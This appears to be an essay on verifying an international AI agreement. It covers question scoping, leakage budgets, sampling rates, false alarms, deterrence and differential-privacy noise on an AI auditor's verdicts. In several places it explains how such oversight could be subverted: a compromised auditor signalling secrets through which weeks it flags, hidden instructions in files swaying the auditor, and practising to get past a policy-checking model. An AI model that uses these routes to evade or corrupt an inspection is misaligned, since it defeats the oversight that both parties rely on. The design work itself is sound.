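Narrow questions limit what chemical inspectors can learn. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains that the restricted mode may prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. The library covers about 5,000 chemicals, but it may not include the one a plant is making. The OPCW updates the library every year. Laboratories supply new data, outside experts validate it, and the OPCW's Executive Council approves each addition.

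The restriction doesn't apply when someone may have used chemical weapons, so investigators can look for chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2015) recommended adding more unlisted chemicals to the library for this purpose. An AI agreement could similarly keep routine questions narrow but let the cleared panel search much more broadly in rare, serious cases.

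### Approving a set of questions

A chemical has a measurable pattern, but whether code "computes a reward" depends on how the auditor interprets those words. The two sides to an AI inspection therefore need to agree on more than a list of topics. They could approve their questions as follows:

1. They derive each question from one rule. The verifier explains what it would do after each possible answer, and they drop any question whose answer wouldn't affect its decision.
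2. They fix the exact wording, the records, the model version and the treatment of doubtful cases. A new model version counts as a new question, because a changed answer could reveal that a record was borderline.
3. They try each question on made-up records.
4. The developer lists what each answer would imply for every secret in its ranking.
5. The developer checks the questions together, including any that the verifier no longer asks but whose answers it still has.
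6. They agree how to admit new questions. Each addition should need both signatures and a fresh joint check, and should take effect only on a fixed date.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a similar way to handle the third step. An outside examiner downloads mock data and uses it to write the audit code. The examiner sends this code to the owners of the real data, and receives the answer to one specific question only if they all approve.

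Testing a question on made-up records can also reveal a leak that nobody would find by reading the question. In the invented inspection, suppose both sides agree that the rule allows code that chooses practice problems. The auditor still wrongly flags 10% of developers that use the secret method, because their code looks suspicious, but only 1% of those that don't. If the verifier is sure that the developer has kept the rule, a flag raises the probability that the developer uses the method from 50% to 91%. The two sides should therefore test each question on made-up records with and without each important secret. If the error rates differ much, they should reject the question or improve the auditor.

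The table shows part of the list for the fourth step, assuming the invented developer has filed no notices.

| Query and answer | What it implies about the training method | What it implies about the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported run above 10^27 FLOP: "pass" | Nothing | In the lower eight bands |
| Unreported run above 10^27 FLOP: "flag" | Nothing | Probably in the upper eight bands, unless the records were doubtful |
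| Reward computed from a chain of thought: "pass" | Slightly less likely, if the method tends to cause false flags | Nothing |
| Reward computed from a chain of thought: "flag" | More likely, if the method tends to cause false flags | Nothing |

The developer should object to any question that would expose a valuable method, whether or not it uses that method, so that its objections don't reveal which methods it uses.

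The joint check grows quickly with the number of questions. Two yes/no questions have four combinations of answers, and ten have 1,024. Ten questions form only 45 pairs, but checking pairs would miss a secret that the verifier could infer only by combining three answers. A small set of questions is safer partly because people can review it properly.

With a *fixed set*, the two sides can do all this before the inspection begins, but the verifier can't follow up on a surprising answer, and a dishonest developer knows exactly where the auditor will look. An *adaptive set*, like the one in Rowstron's prototype, makes it easier to investigate a problem, but it also lets a verifier search for a hidden number, and the developer can't review questions that haven't been written yet.

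A compromise is to agree on the follow-up questions as well. In the invented inspection, a flag for an unreported run might lead to "Did the developer file the notice late?", while a pass would end the questioning. People can check a full tree of yes/no questions by hand if it is three levels deep, with seven questions and eight possible outcomes, but a tree ten levels deep has 1,023 questions.

Rinberg's scope check gives the verifier more freedom than a tree does, since it allows any question that fits the policy. But a tree is better when a developer has one-bit secrets to protect, because a scope check has to recognise bad questions that nobody has seen before. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the trusted party in their design could have limited authority to decide which queries to run, but warn that both sides still need transparency and control.

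### What a question reveals about the verifier

Questions can give away the verifier's secrets as well. If a verifier chooses one question from 1,000 possibilities, its choice can carry up to 10 bits of information. A sudden question about one data centre shows the developer what the verifier suspects. If only a few employees knew about the site, the question may also expose an informant. A question about a secret training method shows that the verifier knows about it, and may reveal the method to a developer that had never heard of it.

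The verifier can hide its suspicions by asking every developer the same routine questions. Suppose an informant has told the verifier about an undeclared data centre. A routine check that compares each developer's chip purchases with the chips at its declared sites could show that some chips are unaccounted for, without naming the site. But routine questions produce more answers, so more information leaks from developers that nobody suspects. They also make it harder to keep a method secret, because every developer sees the question.

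Random selection requires fewer answers. Suppose another invented developer has 20 declared data centres, and each week the two sides draw one at random for a detailed check. If both sides contribute to the draw and neither can control it, the choice reveals nothing about what the verifier suspects. But any particular site has only a 46% chance of being drawn within 12 weeks, so a verifier with an urgent tip may not want to wait. The OPCW gives some types of chemical plant a higher chance of selection because their products are more relevant to the treaty. Weights that are public and apply to whole categories reveal the inspectors' general priorities, but not a tip about one plant.

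A verifier can also seal its questions so that the developer never sees them. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say that outside examiners may not want to share their full criteria with an AI company, because secrecy helps keep a test fair. They write for Tinfoil, which sells the shielded computing service that Rinberg's prototype uses, so they have an interest in promoting this approach. In the *Attestable Audits* (2025) design, an examiner and a regulator agree on the test code and data. The examiner loads both, encrypted, into a shielded processor, and the company separately loads its encrypted model.

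Overhead is becoming less of an obstacle to this arrangement. The *Attestable Audits* prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running a model normally on graphics chips. Newer hardware that shields the graphics chips themselves has a much smaller overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it slowed GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% when examiners also recorded the model's internal activity.

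Sealed questions are reasonable for testing a model if the verifier receives only one overall pass or fail. They are much riskier when the auditor reads a developer's records, because the wording of the question determines which secret the answer reveals. A developer that agrees to even one unseen yes/no question about its training code may give away the most valuable secret that a yes or no can reveal.

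A model inside the sealed environment could check each hidden question against a public policy, but a verifier with a copy of that model could practise getting past it. The verifier could instead commit to a fingerprint of the question and disclose the wording a year later. The developer could then prove that the question was improper, but the secret would already have leaked. A safer option would be for the cleared panel to read each sealed question before it runs and check it against earlier answers, though the verifier would then have to trust the panel not to warn the developer.

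## Setting the number of checks and the number of answers released

After agreeing on the questions, both sides must decide how many records the auditor will examine and how many answers the verifier will receive. A *check* is the auditor's examination of one record against one rule. Its result can stay inside the sealed environment, so the verifier learns nothing from the check itself. The verifier's wish for thorough checking seems to conflict with the developer's wish for secrecy mainly when people assume that every check must produce an answer for the verifier.

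Rowstron's prototype already limits the number of checks and the number of answers released separately. Under its example limits, the auditor could make 2,000 requests for data in a session that releases at most 80 bits, and doubling the requests would not raise the 80-bit limit. Cankaya expects an agreement between states to require screening millions of AI workloads a day, even if inspectors check only a sparse random sample. He would still release as little as possible.

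### The chance of finding a violation

An AI auditor can't always check everything, because some checks are expensive. Cankaya's auditing environment, for example, repeats the computation behind each record. Suppose the auditor in the invented inspection draws 300 records a week at random from a much larger number and checks each against the rule on chains of thought. If a fraction *p* of the records violate the rule, a random record complies with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random records all comply with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So, for an auditor that never misses a violation,

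chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95.1% chance of finding a violation if 1% of the records break the rule, but only about a 26% chance if 0.1% do. A 95% chance requires about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of records that break the rule, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks if 0.1% do. Sampling is a poor way to find a single bad record. If one of the developer's 10,000 records breaks the rule, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.

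If an auditor misses a fraction *m* of the violations it examines, it finds one in each check with probability *p*(1 − *m*), and its chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *m*))^*n*. Missing one violation in five lowers that chance from 95.1% to 91.0%, and about 75 extra checks restore it.

That holds only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the auditor can't recognise this kind of violation at all. The chance of finding one falls to 76%, and no number of checks can raise it above 80%. A different model might help, and so might time. Cankaya wants the developer to keep its records so that inspectors can recheck them with newer software, which means that a cheat must hide its violations from auditors that don't exist yet. (Each recheck that releases a verdict still adds to the leakage.)

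The developer must commit to its records before the draw, and the verifier must not control which records are drawn. If the verifier could choose 299 records it knew were harmless and one that interested it, a single verdict on all 300 would reveal the result for that one. Cankaya has the verifier issue the challenge that selects the records, but a draw that both sides contribute to would be safer.

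### One verdict for many checks

If the auditor released a separate verdict for each of the 300 checks, the verdicts could leak up to 300 bits. Releasing only whether any check failed would limit the leak to 1 bit, and the verifier would be just as likely to learn that a violation exists.

The verifier can't tell which record failed or whether others did too, so it must rely on the cleared panel to judge how serious the violation is.

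More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly fails a compliant record 0.1% of the time. With 300 checks a week, the chance of at least one false failure in a week is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, so a developer that never broke the rule would be flagged in about 13 weeks of the year. A flag would also be weak evidence of a violation. If the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer is breaking the rule in 1% of its records this week, a flag raises that chance only to about 4%.

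The auditor can reduce false alarms before anything leaves the sealed environment. It could flag the week only if at least two checks fail, or it could recheck any failed record and flag the week only if the record fails again. The table compares these rules for 300 records a week, assuming that all errors are independent. The last two columns count only failures caused by real violations.

| The auditor flags the week if | Honest weeks flagged | Chance of catching violations in 1% of records, if the auditor misses none | The same, if it misses 20% |
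|---|---|---|---|
| Any check fails | 26% | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| At least two checks fail | 3.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% |
| Any record fails two checks | 0.03% | 95.1% | 85.4% |

Rechecking is the better choice here. With rechecking, a flag would raise the verifier's suspicion from 1% to about 97%. Waiting for two failures would also let a developer break the rule in one record with almost no risk.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands an odd piece of code will probably misunderstand it again. If the second check corrected only nine in ten false failures, an honest developer would still receive a flag in about 3% of weeks. Using a second model with different weaknesses should work better than running the first model again. Any rechecks must finish before the fixed release time.

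### A limit on flags

Fifty-two weekly verdicts under one rule allow 2^52 possible histories, a capacity of 52 bits. Most of those histories contain dozens of flags, which neither side would tolerate. The two sides can rule them out by agreeing that weekly verdicts stop after the second flag and the cleared panel investigates. The possible histories are then one with no flags, 52 with one flag and 1,326 with two:

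1 + 52 + 1,326 = 1,379 histories, and log2(1,379) = 10.4 bits.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same count to solve a problem in statistics. Analysts often set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test conclusions they reached from other data. Each test reveals a little about the holdout set, so an analyst who keeps adjusting a theory in response may end up with one that fits only that set. The paper's SparseValidate method limits both the number of yes/no questions it answers about the holdout set and the number of answers that report a failure. It stops when it reaches either limit.

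Dwork and colleagues prove that choosing questions adaptively multiplies the chance of an accidental failure by at most the number of possible histories. For much the same reason, the number of outputs limits what an inspection can leak. Their method can answer many questions as long as few of the answers report a failure, and a verifier should expect few failures from a developer that mostly complies.

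They also allow for answers with more than two values, which matters if each flag carries a reason code. With eight codes, a year with at most two flags has 85,281 possible histories, or 16.4 bits. Missing verdicts need a separate limit because an accomplice can cause them deliberately.

| Weekly verdicts stop after | Possible histories in a year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 53 | 5.7 bits |
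| 2 flags | 1,379 | 10.4 bits |
| 3 flags | 23,479 | 14.5 bits |
| 5 flags | 2,893,164 | 21.5 bits |
| No limit | 2^52 | 52 bits |

A limit of two flags keeps the invented developer's 256-bit key safe and protects nearly all of its 1,000-bit training recipe, but it doesn't protect the two smaller secrets. An auditor working for the verifier could convey all 5 bits with one false flag by choosing which week to raise it.

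The limit works only if false alarms are rare. If any failed check triggers a flag, an honest developer will use up its two flags in about eight weeks on average. If a flag requires two failed checks, an honest developer will still use up both flags in more than half of years. With independent rechecks, an honest developer would receive at least one false flag in only about 1.5% of years.

### Reporting less often

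The auditor can keep checking 300 records a week and report monthly or quarterly instead. It finds just as many violations, but the verifier hears about them later. The table again assumes that each check wrongly fails 0.1% of compliant records.

| Reporting interval | Checks per report | Yearly capacity | Yearly capacity with a two-flag limit | Average wait from a failed check to the report | Honest reports flagged without rechecks | With independent rechecks |
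|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 300 | 52 bits | 10.4 bits | 3.5 days | 26% | 0.03% |
| Month | 1,300 | 12 bits | 6.3 bits | 15 days | 73% | 0.13% |
| Quarter | 3,900 | 4 bits | 3.5 bits | 46 days | 98% | 0.39% |

Quarterly reports would be useless without rechecks, because nearly every honest quarter would end in a flag. With rechecks, the best reporting interval depends on how quickly a violation can do harm. A monthly report may come soon enough to stop a three-month training run, but it would come too late to stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model next week.

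An emergency alert might solve this, but its timing can leak a lot of information. A single alert that could arrive on any day of the year, or not at all, has a capacity of 8.5 bits, more than a year of monthly reports with a two-flag limit. Restricting alerts to one fixed day a week would reduce the capacity to 5.7 bits.

### When the budget runs out

A *leakage budget* is an agreed limit on the total leakage. It is most likely to run out when the verifier has most reason to suspect a violation, because each flag counts toward the flag limit. If the verdicts then stopped, a developer could provoke two harmless flags in January and break the rule for the rest of the year. But if the verifier could demand more answers whenever it was suspicious, the budget would no longer limit leakage, because a verifier that wanted secrets could always claim to be suspicious.

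A better plan is to keep checking but change who receives the results. After the second flag, the auditor would examine more records and report to the cleared panel, while the verifier would wait for the panel's decision. The developer would gain nothing by using up the budget, since that would bring in human investigators.

The panel's decision is also an output, so the two sides have to count it in the budget. If the panel answers "violation" or "no violation" on a fixed date, the number of possible histories rises from 1,379 to 2,705, or 11.4 bits. If the two sides also let weekly verdicts resume after a "no violation", with two more flags allowed, one such restart would raise the total to about 19 bits. They should decide whether to allow a restart before the year begins, because by the second flag each side will know which choice suits it better.

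### The design problem

The two sides can now write down what they are trying to achieve:

maximise P(flag if there is a violation), subject to

- log2(number of possible histories) ≤ leakage budget
- P(flag if there is no violation) ≤ agreed limit
- reporting delay ≤ agreed limit

The number of checks affects the chances of catching a violation and of raising a false alarm, but it does not appear in the leakage limit. The two sides should therefore fix the reporting schedule and the flag limit first, then run as many checks as their resources allow.

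Suppose the invented developer accepts up to 7 bits a year under this rule, and the verifier accepts a delay of up to a month. Monthly reports with a two-flag limit meet both conditions, with a capacity of 6.3 bits a year. With 300 checks a week, a monthly report has about a 73% chance of catching violations in 0.1% of records. With 3,000 checks a week, it has the same chance of catching violations in 0.01% of records, and the capacity is still 6.3 bits. More checks may make a truthful verdict more informative, because fewer violations go undetected, but the verdict still can't reveal more than its capacity allows.

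The extra checks take more computing time and cause more false alarms. Even with independent rechecks, an honest developer would now be falsely flagged at least once in about one year out of seven. The developer may also worry that more of its records enter the sealed environment, which matters if the environment is not as well sealed as both sides believe.

### How much detection is enough

An inspection doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to prevent most of them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) made this idea precise for cryptography. Cryptographers usually assume either that the parties follow the rules or that they will cheat in any way they can. The first assumption is often too trusting, and defending against the second takes a lot of computation. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which falls between the two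 and weighs the benefit of cheating against the risk of being caught.

Aumann and Lindell's protocols guarantee a *deterrence factor* ε. If a cheat's strategy would succeed with probability *q*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε*q*. In one protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. Combined with a second safeguard, three copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2 and ten copies give about 9/10. They stress that a party willing to risk being caught may still cheat successfully and learn the other's secrets.

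They distinguish a cheat that keeps its gain even if caught, like a bank robber who may keep the money, from one that gets nothing if caught. This changes how much detection an inspection needs. The earlier condition for deterring a verifier from stealing a secret assumes that a cheat loses its gain if caught. A developer that would keep its gain is harder to deter, because the chance of being caught times the penalty must be at least the full value of the violation.

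If the invented developer would gain $200 million by breaking the rule and the penalty is $1 billion, the inspection needs a 20% chance of catching it to deter it, or about 17% if being caught also means losing the gain. A perfect auditor could reach 20% with 224 checks a week, even if only 0.1% of the records broke the rule. At 300 checks a week, a developer that had to keep breaking the rule would have a 95% chance of being caught within ten weeks. Cankaya relies on the fact that a covert cheat has to stay hidden every time.

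False alarms weaken deterrence, because they punish developers that comply. If every flag brings the penalty, deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a developer's chance of being flagged. Without rechecks, violations in 0.1% of records raise the weekly chance of a flag from 26% to 45%, and this increase of 19 percentage points is slightly too small to deter the invented developer. With independent rechecks, the same violations raise the chance from nearly zero to 26%, which is enough to deter it, even though the auditor raises fewer flags. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of inspections, observes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest, and that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases.

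That chapter belongs to a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. One of its themes is *leadership*, in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. Suppose the verifier could instead choose each week how many records to check. If it believed that the developer always complied, it would be tempted to save money by checking less, and the developer could then start to cheat. A binding promise of 300 checks a week removes that temptation. The developer may know the number as long as it can't predict which records those checks will cover.

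According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), if neither side cares how soon a violation is detected, the inspector can work out the best test from just the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation. But timing usually matters in an AI inspection, so a 95% chance of catching a violation within ten weeks may be of little use if the harm takes only two weeks to occur.

Deterrence also requires proof that others will accept. In the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders without revealing the honest party's data. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. That is plausible for a company with customers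 and shareholders, but a state that expects a lasting military advantage may value the violation more than any penalty others can impose. If such a state can also keep the gain, even certain detection won't deter it, so an agreement needs a way to take the gain back, such as requiring the developer to delete the model.

### OCELOT

Counting possible histories assumes that every output might reveal as much information as it can hold. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) instead counts each disclosure by how much it estimates the disclosure reveals, much as the Beacon budgets deduct more for rare variants. The system protects users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking flights. An agent may have to give an airline its user's name and date of birth, and such disclosures add up over a task.

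OCELOT intercepts each message before it leaves the user's computer and handles it as follows:

1. An AI model, the "defender", marks the sensitive parts and proposes how to release them: unchanged, in a vaguer form, replaced by a harmless template, or not at all.
2. An ordinary program checks the proposal against written rules and looks up the cost of each part in bits. It charges the highest rate for anything that the defender failed to label properly.
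3. The program multiplies the total by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how far the user trusts the recipient.
4. If the charge fits the remaining budget, the program records it and releases the message. Otherwise it tries a less revealing version. If no useful version fits, it refuses or asks the user.

In an illustration with a budget of 4 bits, sending an airline a name uses 1.2 bits and sending a date of birth uses 1.4, which leaves 1.4 bits for the rest of the task.

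None of the 22,585 test runs exceeded its budget. Xie and Li prove that the recorded charges cannot exceed the budget, even if an attacker takes control of the defender, because the program refuses any release that would push the total over the limit. On their main benchmark, the agents completed 91% of their tasks and leaked 0.31 bits on average. CaMeL, which either releases a field in full or blocks it, completed 62% and leaked 0.52 bits. AgentDAM, which estimates leakage but does not limit it, exceeded 4 bits in 53% of runs. Adding a running budget to AgentDAM reduced this to 7%. The remaining overruns occurred because its estimates were sometimes too low.

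The proof covers the arithmetic but not the leakage figures used in it. Xie and Li set each figure by asking two AI models to guess the secret from the released text, then choosing a number of bits meant to cover the models' gain in 95% of cases. The figures covered 96.6% of cases for those two models but only 92.1% for two stronger ones. Gains above the figures were usually small, averaging 0.06 bits in the worst categories, and adding a safety margin and a further check raised coverage to 95.3%. Before those additions, the figures covered 89.4% of cases on a set of 200 tasks that were more realistic and had been written and labelled by people.

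The drop from 96.6% to 92.1% is a warning for AI inspections. A verifier can store every answer and analyse it years later with a much better model, so an estimate of the leak that is high enough today may turn out to be too low. An auditor that secretly serves the verifier is a bigger problem. If the developer nearly always complies, the estimated leak from a "pass" might be a hundredth of a bit, but such an auditor can make the verdict carry a full bit.

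Estimates of how much each answer leaks would still help the two sides compare proposed questions. They would also help divide a total leakage limit among questions when the two sides trust the auditor and worry only about what can be inferred from honest answers. When they don't trust the auditor, they should count each verdict at its full capacity. Under either method, the total limit can be too high to protect a small secret. OCELOT's 4-bit comparison limit would be enough to reveal the exact band of the invented developer's largest run, and is four times what would be needed to reveal whether it used the training method.

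## Adding noise to verdicts with differential privacy

Instead of estimating how much a truthful answer reveals, the two sides can make the answers slightly random, so that an observer can't tell whether an answer reflects the records or chance. *Differential privacy* is the standard way to measure this protection. It compares two sets of records, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

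P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the output doesn't depend on the records at all. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.1 at ε = 0.1, by 2.7 at ε = 1 and by 20 at ε = 3. Seeing the output can't change an observer's odds about that record by more than the same factor, even if the observer already knows every other record.

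No truthful verdict can meet this definition. If one forbidden record turns a "pass" into a "flag", it raises the probability of a flag from 0 to 1, which is more than any multiple of 0.

### Verdicts that are sometimes wrong

*Randomised response* is the simplest way to add noise to a yes/no answer. Survey researchers devised it in the 1960s so that people could answer embarrassing questions without giving themselves away. In an inspection, a small program outside the auditor would release the auditor's verdict unchanged with probability

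e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise release the opposite one. At ε = 1, the verifier receives the true verdict 73% of the time and the false one 27% of the time, and the ratio between the two is e, or about 2.7. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves, in a more general setting with several parties, that no other method with the same ε is more accurate.

The table applies this to the 52 weekly verdicts under one rule of the invented inspection. It assumes that the auditor itself makes no mistakes.

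| ε | True verdicts | False flags a year for an honest developer | Chance that a verdict misses a violation | Verifier's suspicion after a flag, if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 25 | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.5 | 4.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3 | 0.7% | 60% |

At ε = 1, an honest developer would use up a limit of two flags in about seven weeks. An auditor that secretly works for the verifier could also hide its signals among the false flags. The cleared panel can't solve this by reviewing each flag before the verifier sees it, because removing every false flag would also remove much of the noise that provides the protection.

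Neither side must be able to know or control the random draw. A verifier that knew the draw could undo the swap, and an accomplice that controlled it could use it to send a message. Both sides should therefore contribute secret random numbers, which the program combines inside the sealed environment.

Changing the kind of noise can't avoid the false alarms. Under the definition of differential privacy, if an inspection flags an honest developer with probability *f*, it flags a developer with one forbidden record with probability at most e^ε × *f*. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the inspection can catch a single forbidden record at most 2.7% of the time. The limit rises to 20% for three forbidden records and exceeds 100% at five, where it no longer restricts detection. Differential privacy hides individual records, so it's a bad fit for a rule that a single record can break.

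### How the losses add up

Each noisy answer about the same record weakens the protection. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so if one record can change each probability by a factor of e^ε, it can change the probability of *k* answers by a factor of e^(*k*ε). The total loss is therefore *k*ε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) calls this result basic composition. A year of weekly verdicts at ε = 1 gives a total loss of 52. This allows a factor of e^52, or about 4 × 10^22, which makes the guarantee worthless.

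The verifier can overcome much of the noise by taking the majority of repeated verdicts. If the records don't change and each week's noise is new, the majority of five verdicts is wrong 12% of the time, and the majority of a year's verdicts is wrong about one time in 4,600. Keeping the year's total ε to 1 would require an ε of 1/52 for each verdict, and each verdict would then be correct only 50.5% of the time.

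*Advanced composition* can give a lower total if both sides accept a small chance that the limit fails. They add a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition, so that it ignores events with a probability below δ. Steinke proves that *k* answers then have a total loss of at most

ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε²/2.

For 52 answers with an ε of 0.1 each and δ at one in a million, the advanced composition formula gives a total ε of 4.1, compared with 5.2 from simple addition. If each answer has an ε of 1, the formula gives 64, which is worse than the 52 from simple addition. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) includes an older version of the formula, which gives 127, and an exact formula, which gives about 49. Advanced composition is useful for thousands of very noisy answers but hardly helps with a year of weekly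 verdicts.

The loss reaches 52 only if the program leaves all 52 verdicts unchanged, which has a chance of about one in 12 million. The average loss is 24, which still multiplies the verifier's odds by more than 20 billion. Murtagh and Vadhan's results also apply to a verifier that chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

The two sides can avoid some of this loss in three ways:

- The sealed environment can return a stored answer to a repeated question, as the Portuguese Beacon does, at no further cost. But a stored answer at ε = 1 has a 27% chance of being wrong, and it stays wrong. The environment should replace stored answers only on fixed dates, since replacing one whenever a record changes could reveal the change.
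- If each verdict covers only that week's new records, each record affects one verdict and its total loss stays at 1.
- If the auditor draws 300 of 10,000 records at random and the verifier doesn't know which, any one record has only a 3% chance of affecting the verdict. This cuts the loss for each verdict from 1 to about 0.05, and the yearly total to 2.6. A single forbidden record becomes just as hard to find.

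### Spending the budget on alarms

The *sparse vector technique* lets an auditor report "below" many times with no more privacy loss than one noisy answer. It compares numbers with a threshold, so it needs a count, such as how many records failed the week's check. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives a correct version. The technique adds noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which usually produces numbers near zero and, less often, large positive or negative ones. The distribution's *scale* is the average distance of these numbers from zero.

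1. The two sides choose a threshold, a total ε and a maximum number of alarms *c*. They split ε into two parts, ε₁ and ε₂, and work out Δ, the most that one record can change any count.
2. The program adds noise with a scale of Δ/ε₁ to the threshold. It does this once and keeps the result secret.
3. Each week, it adds new noise with a scale of 2*c*Δ/ε₂ to the count of failed records.
4. It releases "above" if the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
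5. It stops after *c* "above" answers.

The whole series satisfies ε-differential privacy, however many times the program answers "below". If changing one record raised every week's count by one, raising the threshold by one would keep every comparison the same. The threshold already contains random noise, so an observer can't tell whether it is one higher. That noise protects all the "below" answers together, using up ε₁. It can't also protect the "above" answers, which would need the threshold to move the other way, so those use up ε₂. This suits inspections that expect compliance, because most weeks should end in "below".

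Suppose the invented auditor rechecks the same 10,000 records every week and can raise at most two alarms, with a total ε of 1 split equally between the threshold and the counts. The noise then has a scale of 2 for the threshold and 8 for each count. With a threshold of 50 failed records, the auditor would falsely flag an honest developer in about 5% of years, if it makes no errors of its own. If 100 records break the rule, each weekly verdict has a 99.9% chance of catching the developer. Adding ordinary noise to each of the 52 weekly counts, with the same total ε, would require a threshold of about 320 for the same rate of false flags.

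But if the auditor checks 300 records and 1% of them break the rule, it should expect three failures, and with three failures the chance of a flag is only 0.15%. More checks would help, but not against a developer that breaks the rule only a few times.

The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues examined six published or proposed versions and found that four did not give the privacy they claimed. Four conditions matter in an inspection:

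- The program must stop at the agreed number of alarms. Two of the faulty versions didn't, and they satisfied the definition for no ε at all.
- The noise on each count must grow with the number of alarms allowed. One version left this out. With 50 alarms allowed, its true ε was about 75 times what it claimed.
- The program must not release the noisy count that caused an alarm, which also gives away something about the secret threshold. It can release a separate private estimate, as the version in *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) does for data about changing networks.
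- One record must have a limited effect on each count. The auditor therefore has to judge each record alone, without remembering the others. Otherwise instructions hidden in one file could change its judgement of thousands.

Both sides could reduce the risk of such mistakes by using code with a machine-checked proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides such a proof for a version in which the questions are fixed in advance.

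An inspection that happens only once may not need the technique. Lyu and colleagues found that when all the questions and data are available at the start, the *exponential mechanism* is more accurate. This mechanism picks an option at random but strongly favours those with high scores. An auditor could use it to choose, from 20 data centres, the two with the most failed records.

### Protecting a record or protecting the developer

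Differential privacy suits secrets that sit in one record, such as a customer's conversation, but a training method may leave traces in hundreds of code files and logs. Suppose the noise ensures that changing one record changes the probability of any verdict by at most a factor of e. If the training method affects 100 records, changing the method could change that probability by up to a factor of e^100.

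Randomised response protects more than this because it can reverse the final verdict, whatever caused it. At ε = 1, one verdict can't change the odds of any fact about the developer by more than a factor of 2.7. This holds even if an accomplice auditor uses the verdict to signal whether the invented developer uses its secret training method. The signal would be right 73% of the time and worth about $16 million to the invented rival, down from $40 million. But the method doesn't change from week to week, so the auditor can repeat the signal. After five verdicts, it would be right 88% of the time and worth $29 million.

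A formula in *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) connects ε to min-entropy leakage, the measure based on the chance of guessing a secret in one try. If a database has *u* records, each with *v* possible values, then

min-entropy leakage ≤ *u* × log2( *v* e^ε / (*v* − 1 + e^ε) ).

For one record with two possible values and ε = 1, the limit is log2(2 × 2.718 / 3.718), or about 0.55 bits. Randomised response leaks exactly this much. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) shows that the same limit applies to any one record in a larger database, if its values are equally likely.

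For 10,000 such records, the limit on leakage from the whole database is about 5,500 bits. A yes/no verdict can leak at most one bit, so counting the possible outputs gives a much tighter limit on what the verifier learns about the developer as a whole. Low min-entropy leakage also doesn't guarantee differential privacy, because a very rare output can rule out one value of a record while barely changing the average leakage.

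### Pufferfish and chosen secrets

*Pufferfish* is a more general privacy definition that lets designers name the facts they want to protect. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri explain the need for it with a flu survey in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016). Flu spreads between people who know each other, so hiding one woman's record doesn't hide her illness if the total shows that everyone around her is ill. Treating the whole group as one record would hide her illness, but the noise required might make the total useless.

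Designers specify three things: the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and the beliefs that an observer might plausibly hold about the data. An output *w* is then ε-Pufferfish private if, for each pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and each set of beliefs θ,

e^−ε ≤ P(*w* given *s*₁ and θ) / P(*w* given *s*₂ and θ) ≤ e^ε.

Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets are the contents of individual records and the records are independent. Designers can also protect a property of a whole dataset. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes one way to do this, *attribute privacy*, in which the secret is a quantity calculated from a sensitive attribute across all the records. For an AI developer, the quantity might be the proportion of code in its training data.

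Pufferfish can need much less noise when a secret has only a weak connection to the verdict. In an earlier example, the auditor wrongly flagged 10% of developers that used the secret method and 1% of those that didn't, so a flag was ten times as likely for a developer that used it. Reversing a random 3.9% of verdicts would reduce this factor to 2.7, which satisfies Pufferfish's definition at ε = 1, but would raise the false flag rate for developers without the method from 1% to 4.8%. Randomised response would have to reverse 27% of verdicts to give the same protection to every possible secret.

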